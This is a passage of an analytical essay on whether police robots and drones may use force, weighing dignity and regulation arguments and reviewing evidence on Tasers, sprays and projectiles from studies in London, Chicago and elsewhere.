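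A foundation that held Axon shares had already asked investors to vote to end the project, in a proposal printed in the company's 2022–2023 annual report. Axon replied with an estimate that police could likely have used a less-lethal drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not explain its method when The Markup asked. At about a thousand deaths a year, the drone would save some 570 lives if it worked every time. It would not always work, and the estimate leaves out any extra force that police might use because they had the drone. Still, if the drone saved even a tenth of that number, refusing it would mean a serious loss of life, and the board's majority agreed that the possible benefit was serious.

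In 2026, Axon's annual report still described the company's goal as a world "where bullets are obsolete" (Axon (2026)). By then Axon had also made the Skydio deal. When EFF wrote about the Taser drone that June, it mentioned the pause but did not mention a restart.

The episode partly supports the argument about spread. The proposed use moved from armed standoffs to school ceilings before Axon had a working product. But it was still only a company's plan, and public pressure stopped it before any police department could use the drone. Some board members had also feared that if Axon went first, competitors would follow with fewer safeguards. Axon held back, but a competitor put pepper-spray drones into schools anyway, which helps explain why EFF now wants laws.

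### Necessity and dignity

*Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (Asaro, 2016) starts from the premise that violence is normally unacceptable for humans and robots alike. The state makes an exception for police so that they can keep the peace and protect people from immediate threats. Asaro later argued that officers who kill nearly always say they were defending themselves, which a robot can't claim because "a robot has no right to self-defense". Supporters of graded machines use the same fact to predict that robots will use less force, while Asaro concludes that robots are entitled to use less. Neither view rules out force to defend someone else, which is what the school drones are for.

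Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous weapons should never target people, in war or in policing. Part of its case is about what machines can do, so better machines could overturn that part. Officers read tone of voice and facial expression to decide whether force is necessary, and the report expresses doubt that software can do this as well as a person. It also says that no one can fully program the judgment behind proportionality in advance, and that officers often calm people down by appealing to their reason or feelings.

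The dignity argument is different, because Human Rights Watch says it would hold even if autonomous weapons made no errors. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Every person has a worth that others must take into account before they use lethal force.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth can take it into account.
3. A machine does not understand this, and handles the person as data.
4. So a machine that kills someone violates their dignity, even if a human officer would have been right to shoot.

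Heyns made much the same argument. He wrote that people should not become casualties of an "unthinking entity" because they happened to be in its way.

The argument is valid, but it is about killing, and most graded machines would mainly spray, shock or push. Heyns (2017) noted that police might fit less-lethal weapons to autonomous machines. Extending the argument to these machines requires a broader first premise, that nobody may hurt a person at all without considering them as a person, which is harder to accept. An electric fence shocks whoever touches it, and few people think the fence violates anyone's dignity. A defender of the argument could answer that a fence stays where it is and people can avoid it, whereas a robot picks someone out and goes after them. This difference is real, and it suggests that the objection is strongest against machines that choose their targets.

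Another reply is that dignity may matter less to the person than survival. Someone about to be shot by a frightened officer would probably rather be sprayed by a machine, and an officer who fires in panic hasn't given much thought to the worth of a life either. Human Rights Watch could answer that the officer was capable of weighing that worth and can be punished for failing to. But anyone who treats the dignity argument as an absolute ban has to accept the ban even where the machine would have saved lives, and no experiment can settle whether the ban is worth those deaths.

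Heyns also objected to human-controlled drones. The University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* quotes him as saying that such a drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as use the minimum force and help people in need. This is again a claim about ability, and whether it is true depends on the machine. A drone can't take someone gently by the arm, but the school drones have carried medical supplies in a drill.

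The dignity argument doesn't apply to remote-controlled machines, because the decision is made by a person who can understand what a life is worth. One expert, writing about Dallas for the Future of Life Institute, saw no legal difference between the command that set off the robot's bomb and a sniper pulling a trigger. The case against today's remote-controlled drones therefore depends mainly on the predictions about threshold, cost and spread, and strict rules might prevent some of those outcomes.

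## The case for allowing it only under a human operator and narrow rules

Supporters of the conditional position would let police use some force through a robot if a trained person decides on each use, written rules list the permitted situations in advance, and an elected body, such as a city council, has approved the program.

Suppose a man with a pistol has shut himself in an apartment with his brother. Officers pull back and send in a drone with a Taser. The pilot talks to the man first. If he points the pistol at his brother, the pilot asks a supervisor to unlock the Taser. The supervisor checks that the man is armed and that the city's list of permitted uses covers the situation, and then the pilot decides whether to fire. Someone reviews the video afterwards. If the man were alone, unarmed and refusing to come out, the Taser would stay locked.

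Few people fully hold this position, but the four members of Axon's ethics board who voted for a trial did. Friedman and colleagues report that democratic approval was particularly important to some of them. Rick Smith, who sells the weapons, holds a version of it. The most detailed rules come from people who don't want police to use armed robots yet. Isaacs and colleagues set out conditions for robots to use force but stress that they are not recommending it. Isaacs supports a moratorium until there is much more research, but said in Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* that weaponizing robots might someday be appropriate. Even the board members who voted against Axon's trial helped write its safeguards, because they understood that the company might go ahead anyway.

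### Why not a ban?

The main reason to allow these robots is that police shoot so many people in the United States that a weapon able to replace even some of those shootings could save many lives. Isaacs and colleagues add that if a ban stopped police from using a robot that could have saved many people, voters might turn against the ban, and lawmakers might then deregulate in a hurry and leave the public worse off than careful rules would have. This is a guess about politics, and the backlash could also go the other way. Isaacs warns police that a bad enough incident could get their robots banned.

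The law professor Elizabeth Joh called for rules early, in *Policing Police Robots* (2016), written after the Dallas bombing. Joh later predicted that police will reject any ban on lethal robots once criminals start using them. Isaacs and colleagues call this argument largely rhetorical because a police robot would help only if it could disable the criminal's robot.

They also fear that police agencies will make up their own rules if nobody else writes any. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told Governing that most departments have no policies on drones and robots. But a ban is also a rule, so this fear is no reason to reject the ban EFF proposes, only a reason to act.

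### Why not the rules officers already have?

Isaacs and colleagues reject the simplest alternative, which is to let a robot's operator do whatever an officer may do, because many police powers exist to protect officers. An officer who stops someone on suspicion may pat them down for weapons because a hidden knife could kill the officer, but a robot's operator faces no such danger. Similarly, police may be justified in using force against someone who shoots at them, but that hardly justifies force against someone who shoots at a robot.

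Isaacs and colleagues would keep the rules that protect the public, because an arbitrary search harms a person just as much when a robot carries it out. They would reconsider the powers, however, so the operator would face a stricter standard than the officer.

Christof Heyns argued in a 2014 report to the United Nations that technology that gives police better control over force also gives them "heightened responsibility" for using it. UN Human Rights says there are limits on using force remotely in policing, partly because distance makes it harder to assess a situation and resolve it peacefully. Smith doesn't share this concern about distance, but he agrees that operators have a greater responsibility. According to DroneDJ (2022), he proposed that drone operators who are not in immediate danger must de-escalate whenever possible and use the minimum force necessary.

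### The conditions and what they are for

The table compares the ethics board's safeguards for its proposed Taser-drone trial with the conditions in *Regulating Police Robots*. Friedman and Isaacs worked on both documents, so the overlap is not independent agreement.

| Condition | Friedman and colleagues | Isaacs and colleagues | Harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | A person decides on each use, with no standing orders to fire | No autonomous weapons | Fatal malfunctions, and injuries for which nobody answers |
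| Listed uses | The policy forbids every use it does not name | Possibly only less-lethal force that replaces lethal force | Added use, and spread to routine work |
| Elected approval | Lawmakers authorize the program | Lawmakers authorize narrowly defined robots | Police arming robots without public consent |
| De-escalation | Operators try it first unless the suspect is an imminent threat to others | Strong requirements, because the operator is safe | Force where talk or time would have worked |
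| Supervisor's lock | The weapon stays locked until a supervisor confirms that policy allows its use | The same | Hasty or forbidden uses |
| Presence | The operator is at the scene and, if safe, can see the drone and the suspect | No such condition | Misreading events on a screen |
| Training | Flying and aiming, the law, and de-escalation | New training for remote force | Hitting bystanders, and misuse |
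| Technical standards | Accuracy in different weather, and protection against misfires and hacking | Minimum safety standards | Accidents and hijacking |
| Review | An investigation and public report after each use | An independent, public review after each use | Hidden abuse |
| Control over buyers | The maker vets police agencies and can disable the weapon | The same | Weapons in the hands of abusive agencies |

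Heyns's report describes a machine that the human-decision rule would exclude. A German company had developed an automatic system that releases tear gas if someone ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. This is a graduated response with two steps, but no human decides whether to release the gas. The system could gas a burglar or a person who didn't understand the warning.

The Policing Project's *Accountability*, part of its policy framework for police robots, recommends that only a human operator hold a two-way conversation through a robot. This would prevent a department from letting a chatbot negotiate with a suspect. The operator should begin by giving their name and agency. The robot should also log commands automatically, so that investigators can find out who gave each one.

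Allowing robots to use force only as a substitute for police gunfire would do the most to prevent added uses of force, but this condition is also the hardest to apply. A supervisor can check on video whether a man has a gun, but can only guess whether officers would otherwise have shot him. Officers behind good cover might have waited for hours. A department that assumes officers would have shot any armed man will count some added uses of force as substitutions.

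The same condition would also remove most of the force ladder, whose many small steps are why some people favor graded machines. If an operator may spray someone only when an officer could lawfully have shot them, the operator cannot use the spray as a moderate response to moderate resistance. The robot could still talk and wait, but it could use force only as a substitute for shooting.

Requiring approval from elected officials gives them the decision but doesn't guarantee that they will decide cautiously. Isaacs and colleagues want this requirement partly because New York's police bought two kinds of robot with money from seized property, without asking the city council. They also want lawmakers to define each approved robot narrowly, so that police have to ask again when the technology changes. Ryan Calo, a law professor and former member of Axon's board, argued in a Policing Project (2023)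 press release that residents, rather than industry or police, should decide what robots do in their communities.

Residents may well refuse to allow such robots. In July 2026 a proposal for a free 75-day trial of Skydio drones failed in the Minneapolis City Council on a 6–6 vote, according to sUAS News' *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026). Residents had submitted 165 pages of written testimony against it. The drones would have streamed video from emergency calls, which is much milder than using force.

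The presence rule would forbid the school drones, because their pilots sit in Austin. The ethics board designed it for armed standoffs, where an operator usually has time to reach the scene. In a school shooting, waiting for an operator to arrive would defeat the drones' purpose. The conditions Isaacs and colleagues propose might allow the drones, since spraying an active shooter replaces shooting him, and a sworn officer must already authorize force.

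### Should mild force be easier to authorize?

People who favor strict rules disagree about how much force to allow. Smith would allow only non-deadly force. The ethics board agreed that a drone with a firearm was out of the question, but it took a Taser seriously enough to design a trial. They are more open to milder weapons because mistakes with them usually do less damage. A person whom police spray by mistake will probably recover, unlike someone they blow up.

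Heyns's warning about the "less lethal" label, by contrast, supports equally strict limits. The Policing Project's framework rules out lethal and non-lethal force by robots, and allows physical contact only in limited situations, such as protecting someone during a rescue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* proposes a stricter rule for the border that would bar robots from spraying, shooting or striking anyone, even with an officer controlling them.

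The wording of the rules matters because a robot can use force without a weapon. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself, Governing reports. When he ran out, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. A rule that listed only weapons would have covered the tear gas but not the pinning.

San Francisco's short-lived 2022 policy let only a few top officials approve the use of robots to kill, according to The Week's *The rise and regulation of killer police robots*. EFF considers the ban that replaced it too narrow because it covers only deadly force.

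Both sides have a point, because they are worried about different mistakes. Lethal force requires a much more serious threat than spray does. But police will have many more occasions to use spray, so small mistakes could add up, and an unnecessary use is less likely to make the news. So it makes sense to require a lesser threat for spray than for a bomb, but to keep the approval, logging and review just as strict.

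### Objections from both sides

Opponents of armed robots reply that mission creep would weaken the rules too. Once a city has paid for a drone and trained its pilots, extending the list of permitted targets from gunmen to people with knives seems to add little cost. In Common Dreams (2022), the ACLU dismisses many of the life-saving examples as "movie-plot" scenarios.

The ethics board considered selling the Taser drone as a service, which would let Axon cut off a department that broke the rules. This could work, but it relies on Axon to punish its own customer. The Policing Project would add outside audits and either a right for injured people to sue or an independent body that could compensate them.

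Lawsuits alone may not be enough to compensate people injured by robots. Under a US doctrine called qualified immunity, officers usually don't have to pay unless an earlier court decision found nearly identical conduct unlawful. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police may not release a dog on someone who is lying down, but the court found that case too different. New robots will keep creating new situations, so the first people they injure may often lose in court. Isaacs and colleagues therefore also propose a compensation scheme outside the courts.

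Supporters of graded machines worry, conversely, that strict rules will prevent a use of force that would have saved a life. A supervisor may take 20 seconds to approve a shot when a hostage has only 10 seconds left. A list of permitted uses may also fail to cover the emergency that actually happens. Probably no department's list before 2016 included a bomb on a bomb-disposal robot, yet a grand jury later found that the Dallas police had been justified in using one. Governor Newsom made a similar point about less-lethal force when he vetoed California's bill.

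An exception for unforeseen emergencies would solve this problem, but it would also give police the vague permission that opponents expect them to stretch. The ACLU replies that cases where an armed robot saves lives are likely to be rare. That may be true, but preventing even a few deaths could outweigh the harm from many uses of pepper spray.

### The questions that divide the three positions

Some of the disagreement is moral, such as whether a machine that chooses its own target violates that person's dignity. Most of the rest depends on factual questions:

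1. **How often does a less-lethal weapon replace a gun, and how often does it replace talking, waiting or hands?** Supporters of graded machines expect mostly substitution in dangerous encounters, while opponents expect added use to outweigh it. The conditional position needs a rule that can keep the first and prevent the second.
2. **Does a force ladder hold people back or lead them upward?** A list of steps may remind an operator to start low, or suggest that each failed step calls for the next.
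3. **Does distance make operators patient or careless?** They have no reason to fear for themselves, but they see the person only on a screen.
4. **How do people react to a machine that threatens them?** They might surrender, panic, fail to understand or attack it.
5. **Can an operator or a program recognize a threat, and a surrender, quickly enough?** If neither can, extra steps won't help.
6. **Does human approval catch mistakes?** A supervisor who approves every request adds delay and little else.
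7. **Can owners or outsiders turn the machine to other purposes?** This includes using it to punish or intimidate people, as well as hacking it.
8. **Do the rules last after the purchase?** If they do, the conditional position offers most of the benefit with less of the risk. If they usually don't, a ban looks better, even at the cost of some lives that a robot could have saved.

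## Do less-lethal weapons replace worse force or add to it?

The total harm from police use of force is the number of times officers use each kind of force multiplied by the average harm per use, added up across all kinds. A new weapon helps if it lowers this total. A Taser lowers the total when an officer uses it instead of a gun, and usually raises the total when the officer would otherwise have talked.

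As a hypothetical example of how the two effects trade off, suppose that half of the people police shoot at die and that a Taser kills one in every 1,000 people it shocks. Using a Taser instead of a gun then cuts expected deaths from 0.5 to 0.001, a reduction of 0.499. Using a Taser on someone the officer would otherwise have talked to adds 0.001, so 499 of these added uses cancel the benefit of avoiding one shooting.

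Counting injuries changes the answer a lot. Suppose one Taser use in ten puts the person in hospital, everyone who survives a shooting goes there too, and 50 hospital stays weigh as much as one death. A shooting then scores 0.51 and a Taser use 0.003, and only 169 added uses cancel the gain. In general, the break-even number is

N = (G − T) / (T − A)

where G is the harm of a shooting, T is the harm of a Taser use, and A is the harm of whatever the officer would have done in the added cases. Talking makes A zero. If the officer would have wrestled the person to the ground, A might be 0.002, and N rises to 507. If wrestling hurts people as much as the Taser does, the added uses cost nothing, however many there are. This complicates the idea of added use, because a Taser in place of a tackle is a higher step on most force ladders but may do less damage.

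The formula leaves out pain and fear, and a Taser shock hurts a great deal even when it leaves no injury. Counting pain and fear would make N smaller.

### A trial among unarmed police

A randomized trial is the strongest design for testing what a Taser adds, and police in the City of London, the capital's financial district, ran one from June 2016 to June 2017. They were the first force in England and Wales to test giving Tasers to ordinary frontline officers. *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 400 frontline shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one, covering 5,981 incidents in total.

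Officers carrying a Taser used force 48% more often than officers on the Taser-free shifts. Colleagues without a Taser on the same shifts used force 19% more often, and use of force rose 23% across the whole police force. Suspects assaulted officers six times on the Taser shifts and three times on the others. Yet officers drew Tasers only nine times all year and fired them twice. People made five complaints about the Taser shifts and nine about the others, and the University of Cambridge, where Ariel works, reported no increase in injuries to suspects.

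The trial counted restraint, handcuffing and CS spray, a chemical irritant, as force, and Tasers were discharged only twice, so nearly all the added force was something other than the Taser. Ariel attributes the rise to the weapons effect, the hypothesis that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive, so that suspects turn hostile and officers respond. Ariel takes the figures for injuries and complaints as evidence that the police didn't start the trouble. But carrying a Taser could also make officers bolder, and the people they then handcuff may be unhurt and never complain. Ariel concedes that the study did not examine how anyone made decisions.

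Ché Donald, vice chair of the Police Federation of England and Wales, which represents rank-and-file officers, criticized the results in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. Donald pointed out that the City of London force has fewer than 700 officers and an unusual setup, and called the assaults a "tiny number" for such a large claim. Donald added that officers with Tasers go to more of the dangerous calls, so they meet more violence.

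Donald is right about the assaults. If Tasers made no difference, nine assaults would still split six to three or more unevenly by chance about half the time, and 14 complaints would split nine to five or more unevenly about four times in ten. Neither count supports a conclusion, so anyone who dismisses the extra assaults should also dismiss the drop in complaints. The evidence for the rise in force is stronger, because Ariel and colleagues found it statistically significant.

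The objection that officers with Tasers are sent to more dangerous calls is weaker. *Policing with (and without) Tasers* (2026), an analysis of a 2019 survey of the police workforce in England and Wales, confirms that police forces concentrate Tasers among frontline officers, so simply comparing officers with and without them would mislead. Randomizing the shifts avoids most of that problem. If controllers sent the Taser officer to the worst calls on each shift, some of the 48% increase would reflect the calls. But moving calls between colleagues on a shift can't raise the shift's total, and force rose 23% overall. The objection could explain this rise only if Taser shifts took dangerous calls that other units normally handled, which is possible.

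The trial can't show whether Tasers prevent shootings, because the frontline officers in it carried no guns. For such police, G almost never applies, so any force Tasers add is almost entirely a loss unless they replace batons or fists. British forces have expanded Taser use anyway. Elliott Davies and Glorney cite official figures of just over 34,000 uses in England and Wales in the year to March 2022, about double the rate four years earlier. According to Omega Research Foundation's *Taser 10* (2025), the government has since approved a model that can fire ten shots.

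### Chicago, where officers carry guns

Until March 2010, Chicago's police issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. The department then gave about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, Ba and Grogger (2018) used this change to estimate how Tasers affected police use of force, based on 36,112 incidents that officers reported between 2005 and 2015. Of these, 733 involved firearms, far more than in any earlier study.

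To separate the effect of the new Tasers from other things that changed in Chicago, such as crime, Ba and Grogger compared patrol officers with the city's sergeants, who had Tasers all along. They subtracted the change among sergeants from the change among patrol officers and attributed the difference to the new Tasers. For sergeants, they counted only incidents handled without patrol officers, because before 2010 patrol officers may have called sergeants in to bring a Taser.

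They also split the later years in two. In 2012 the department bought a new model and retrained its officers, and by then Axon's training materials included more about medical risks and officers' legal liability. The table gives reported incidents per 100 officers per month.

| | Before March 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
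| Sergeants | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Estimated effect of the new Tasers | | +0.28 | −0.37 |

In the first two and a half years, the Tasers raised total force by just over 10%, though this result was only marginally significant. Patrol officers used Tasers much more and other force only slightly less, and the force they replaced was mostly milder than a Taser. After the retraining, Tasers reduced total force by an estimated 14%, replacing punches and batons as well as milder force.

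Patrol officers used force about as often after 2012 as they had before they got Tasers. The estimated fall comes from comparing them with sergeants, whose use of force rose, and assuming that patrol officers would have followed the same trend without Tasers. Ba and Grogger found that total force had moved in parallel in the two groups before 2010. Modeling the changes as percentages gave similar estimates, but 7 of the 13 checks for parallel movement then failed, so the sergeants may be a poor guide to what patrol officers would have done.

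The evidence for the early rise has a weakness too. Chicago's officers had to report every Taser use, but they had to report the mildest force, such as a simple hold, only if the person was hurt or claimed to be. If an officer used a Taser instead of a hold that would have gone unreported, the recorded number of incidents would rise even though the officer had used force no more often.

Ba and Grogger found no evidence that Tasers reduced the use of guns in either period, and they reached the same conclusion in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). The study can't rule out that Tasers sometimes replace guns, because patrol officers used a gun only about 0.05 times per 100 officers a month. The 95% confidence interval for the later period runs from a fall of more than four-fifths to a rise of about a fifth, so the study might have missed the effect even if Tasers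 had prevented half of the department's shootings.

Before the change, an officer got hurt in about 32% of patrol officers' incidents. The Tasers cut this share by 6.5 percentage points at first and 4.5 later. The people officers confronted got hurt as often as before, and the share of incidents involving Black or Hispanic people did not change.

In Ba and Grogger's simple model, officers choose the option that minimizes time, risk of injury, risk of discipline and, so far as they care about it, harm to the other person. Officers may therefore use a new mid-range weapon in place of both more and less forceful options. In Chicago, officers were injured in 16.5% of incidents in which they used a Taser, against 53.6% of those in which they punched, kicked or used a baton, which gives them a strong reason to switch to the Taser. A Taser can also be quicker than talking, and some researchers worry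 that officers will use it for that reason, which they call "lazy cop syndrome".

### Comparisons between departments

Most studies of Tasers address the narrower question of how often people get hurt once police use force. *Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, 2009) pooled 24,380 incidents from 12 US departments between 1998 and 2007. Allowing for other features of the incident, a Taser or similar weapon cut the odds of injury to the suspect by 65%, and pepper spray cut them by 69%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 40% of suspects would otherwise have been hurt, a 65% cut in the odds would bring that down to about 19%.

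This is a large benefit for people against whom police were going to use force anyway. But it doesn't account for force that police would not otherwise have used, because the data include only incidents in which police used force. Suppose police use force 100 times a year and hurt 40 people. Then they get Tasers and also shock 100 people they would otherwise have talked to, hurting 20 of them. The injury rate falls from 40% to 30%, but the number of people hurt rises from 40 to 60.

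Ba and Grogger found only two earlier studies that counted total force before and after police adopted Tasers. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 use-of-force incidents in the year before adoption and 469 in the year after. In the other study, recorded force rose sharply in Orlando and fell in Austin, though the Austin figures may be counts of officers rather than incidents. The researchers did not attribute the increases to Tasers, and a rise in crime could have caused them.

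One of the two main sources of evidence that Tasers replace guns is a training exercise by Sousa and colleagues, which Ba and Grogger describe. When faced with a potentially lethal threat, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of 32 officers who had both weapons. The difference was significant, but officers in a training exercise can't be killed for choosing the wrong weapon, so they may have been more willing to try the Taser than they would be on the street.

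The other is a national comparison of policies. In *The influence of agency policies on conducted energy device use*, Ferdik, Sevigny and colleagues (2014) studied a representative sample of US police agencies and found that those with looser rules used Tasers more and fatally shot fewer people. This pattern would appear if Tasers were replacing guns. They suggested that departments consider more liberal policies, but acknowledged that their design could not establish a cause. A quiet town might have both relaxed rules and few shootings, and a department might tighten its rules because one of its officers had just shot someone.

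Reviews haven't settled the question. *Can police use of less-than-lethal weapons reduce harm* (Sheppard and Welsh, 2022) covered 12 studies. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that this review found no significant effect of Tasers on injuries to citizens. But the review's studies of policy changes linked looser Taser rules to less harm overall. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that under loose rules officers use the Taser in low-risk cases instead of their hands, which would make A in the formula fairly large. A newer meta-analysis by the American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2025) included any kind of reform, policy, program or training in the United States. It measured how often police used force and how many complaints they received, which would cover the number of uses but not the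 harm each one did.

### Deaths after departments adopted Tasers

Lee, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2009), in *Relation of Taser (Electrical Stun Gun) Deployment to Increase in In-Custody Sudden Deaths*, asked 126 California police and sheriff's departments for yearly counts of deaths, from five years before they adopted Tasers to five years after. Fifty departments supplied usable figures on sudden deaths in custody, meaning unexpected deaths in which officers had not used lethal force.

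Before Tasers, the rate averaged 0.93 deaths per 100,000 arrests. In the first full year with them it was 5.96, more than six times as high. Over the next four years it fell to 1.44, which was not significantly different from the rate before Tasers. In the 21 departments that also supplied figures on fatal police shootings, these rose from 6.66 to 15.1 per 100,000 arrests in the first full year, then fell to 9.1.

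Lee and colleagues suspect that officers used the new weapon too freely, which may have escalated some confrontations into shootings, and that departments then learned from the deaths. Chicago's experience was similar in that force rose at first and the estimated effect reversed after retraining.

However, the sixfold rise is based on few deaths. The departments surveyed averaged about 2,900 arrests a year, and 40 of them supplied data for the first full year. That implies roughly 117,000 arrests and about seven deaths, when one would have been normal. Lee and colleagues also didn't ask whether officers had used a Taser on the people who died.

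They argue that a general rise in crime is an unlikely explanation, because departments adopted the weapon in different years. A local rise is more plausible. If a city buys Tasers because violence there is getting worse, both kinds of death may rise together even if the Taser causes none of them. This would explain the doubling of fatal shootings at least as well as careless Taser use would. But several cities with well-publicized Taser deaths refused to supply data, so the true rise could have been larger.

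### How much harm one use does

Nielsen and colleagues pooled 19 studies, most of them from the United States, of injuries to people in real police encounters. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,348 incidents from 17 large US agencies between 2015 and 2019. It estimates what would have happened if officers had used the same weapon in every incident, holding constant factors such as resistance and whether the person was armed. Its impact weapons category includes batons and rubber bullets.

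| Kind of force | Injured, all studies (Nielsen and colleagues) | Injured, higher-quality studies (Nielsen and colleagues) | Hospitalized or killed, estimate (Petersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6% | 4% |
| Taser | 24.5% | 26.8% | 13% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% | 16% (all impact weapons) |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% | 37% |
| Hands and other physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% | not covered |

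Both sources found spray the least harmful. Petersen and colleagues note that many departments rank spray and Tasers as equal, although a Taser is about three times as likely as spray to put someone in hospital. The figures for hands-on force are less certain, because they fall by almost half when only the better studies are counted, which leaves them close to the Taser's. So the data don't establish whether using a Taser instead of a tackle reduces harm.

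Three people died in the incidents that Petersen and colleagues studied, two after a Taser was used and one after a police dog was used. Officers used Tasers in about 72% of the incidents, so the two Taser deaths work out to roughly one in 850 uses, close to the hypothetical rate of one in 1,000. But with only two deaths, the true rate could be from about one in 7,000 to one in 230. The agencies in the study also had an unusually high number of shootings, so their encounters may have been more dangerous than most.

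It is also hard to determine which deaths the Taser caused. In one US study of 1,201 people that Nielsen and colleagues reviewed, two people collapsed 5 and 20 minutes after the shock and died. One had heart disease and cocaine in the blood, and the other had taken antipsychotic drugs. A medical examiner decided that the Taser had not contributed to either death. The death rate from the Taser in that study was zero if one accepts this finding, or about one in 600 if one attributes both deaths to the Taser.

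Some deaths after Taser shocks look more like the result of added uses of force than of avoided shootings, though nobody can know what the officers would have done without Tasers. Open Vallejo, a California news site, obtained records of a 21-year-old man who died after a Taser shocked him almost continuously for 2 minutes and 54 seconds as he tried to crawl away. The authorities ruled his death an accident. Reuters' *As death toll keeps rising, US communities start rethinking Taser use* (2019) describes three men who died after Taser shocks in a single California county in 2018. All three were unarmed and had histories of mental illness, and police said the confrontation with one began because he wouldn't stop walking in traffic.

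Gunshots still kill far more people than Tasers do. Ciara McCarthy reports that gunshots caused 89% of the 2015 deaths in The Counted, a tally of deaths by US police, and that 4% were related to Tasers. If Tasers caused all of the Taser-related deaths, and none of those people would have died otherwise, Tasers would have offset those deaths by preventing about one in 23 of the fatal shootings that would have happened without them. That is a small share, but none of the adoption studies is precise enough to show whether Tasers prevented that many. The comparison also leaves out people whom Tasers injured but did not kill.

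Less-lethal weapons could replace some shootings. More than 40% of the people US police fatally shoot don't have a gun, according to the Police Executive Research Forum. Police could more plausibly use a Taser on these people, although someone charging with a knife may leave no time to try one.

#### Rubber bullets, tear gas and pepper spray

Impact projectiles have a much worse safety record than irritants. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar et al., 2017) reviews 26 articles on rubber and plastic bullets, beanbag rounds and similar projectiles. Of 1,984 injured people, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Hits to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths and more than four-fifths of the disabilities. Haar and colleagues concluded that the projectiles are too inaccurate and too dangerous to use on crowds.

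Haar, Iacopino and colleagues (2017), in *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, did the same for tear gas and pepper spray. They found 31 studies with 5,131 injured people, of whom two died and 58 had permanent disabilities. About three-quarters of the injuries were minor. Severe injuries were more likely with long exposure or with large amounts of the chemical in an enclosed space. Canisters and other munitions that hit people caused 231 injuries, more than a quarter of them severe.

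Both reviews cover people with documented injuries, so neither gives a rate per use. Someone who goes home with a bruise or stinging eyes may never appear in the data, so the 53 deaths among 1,984 people in the projectile review do not mean that a rubber bullet kills 2.7% of the people it hits. In the irritant review, more than 3,600 of the 5,131 people came from one American poison-control system. But missing minor injuries would affect both reviews, and the share of injured people who died was about 70 times higher for projectiles than for irritants, a gap too big for record-keeping alone to explain.

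Physicians for Human Rights' 2023 update, *Lethal in Disguise 2*, gives much larger numbers. It counted more than 119,000 people injured by irritants since 2015 and about 2,000 by projectiles, according to NCJA's *Report counts injuries in thousands from crowd dispersing devices*. Haar, the lead author, said the data could not provide a total for deaths. Most of the cases came from emergency rooms.

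When poor records understate the harm a weapon does per use, police may also use it more often. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a review of eye injuries, warns that underreporting the risks of projectiles may lead to increasingly liberal use.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what force the Taser could replace. London's frontline officers had no guns, so the trial could detect added force but not avoided shootings. Chicago's officers carried guns but used them so rarely that even 11 years of records left a wide margin of error. A training exercise can present every officer with a lethal threat, which is why Sousa and colleagues could find a large effect with only 64 people.

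The studies also measured different outcomes. MacDonald and colleagues measured injuries per incident, Ferdik and colleagues measured fatal shootings, and Ariel and colleagues measured how often officers used any force. All three findings could hold in the same city, where officers might handcuff more people, injure a smaller share of those they used force on, and fatally shoot slightly fewer people.

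Taser injury rates depend heavily on how injury is defined, because a Taser fires small barbed probes that pierce the skin. Ba and Grogger cite a study by Kaminski and colleagues in which Tasers injured 81% of people if the punctures counted as injuries and 32% if they didn't. Among the 19 studies that Nielsen and colleagues collected, one found that the Taser reduced the risk of injury by 87% compared with other force, and another found that it raised the risk almost 14-fold. Only two of the 19 clearly stated that they left punctures out, and both found large reductions.

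Definitions of "use" also vary. The Police Federation says officers in England and Wales resolve 85% of incidents involving a Taser by putting its red aiming dot on the person, without firing. Aiming does almost no physical harm, so a dataset that counts it as a use will show a much lower injury rate than one that counts only shocks. Nielsen and colleagues complain that many studies don't make clear whether they count aiming.

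Officers choose their weapons to suit the situation. If they save the Taser for people who are armed, on drugs or fighting, it will have a bad injury record even if it is the best choice in each case. Petersen and colleagues adjusted for whether the person had a weapon or resisted, but police forms don't record everything an officer sees.

### Applying the figures to machines

No comparable data exist for armed police robots, so any estimate has to start with data on police officers and adjust for the differences. Some of these adjustments weaken the case for arming robots. The clearest benefit in Chicago was fewer injuries to officers, but a remote operator is safe whether or not the robot carries a weapon. A drone also can't hold or tackle anyone, so unless it replaces an officer who would have done so, its milder alternatives are talking and waiting. That makes A close to zero, which means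 fewer added uses are needed to cancel out the benefit of one avoided shooting.

A less-lethal drone might replace some police shootings of people who have guns, which a handheld Taser rarely could, because an operator can risk losing a drone. Axon estimates that such a drone could have been used in 57% of fatal police shootings. That is higher than the share of people without guns that the Police Executive Research Forum's figure suggests, so the estimate depends on drones replacing some shootings of people who have guns.

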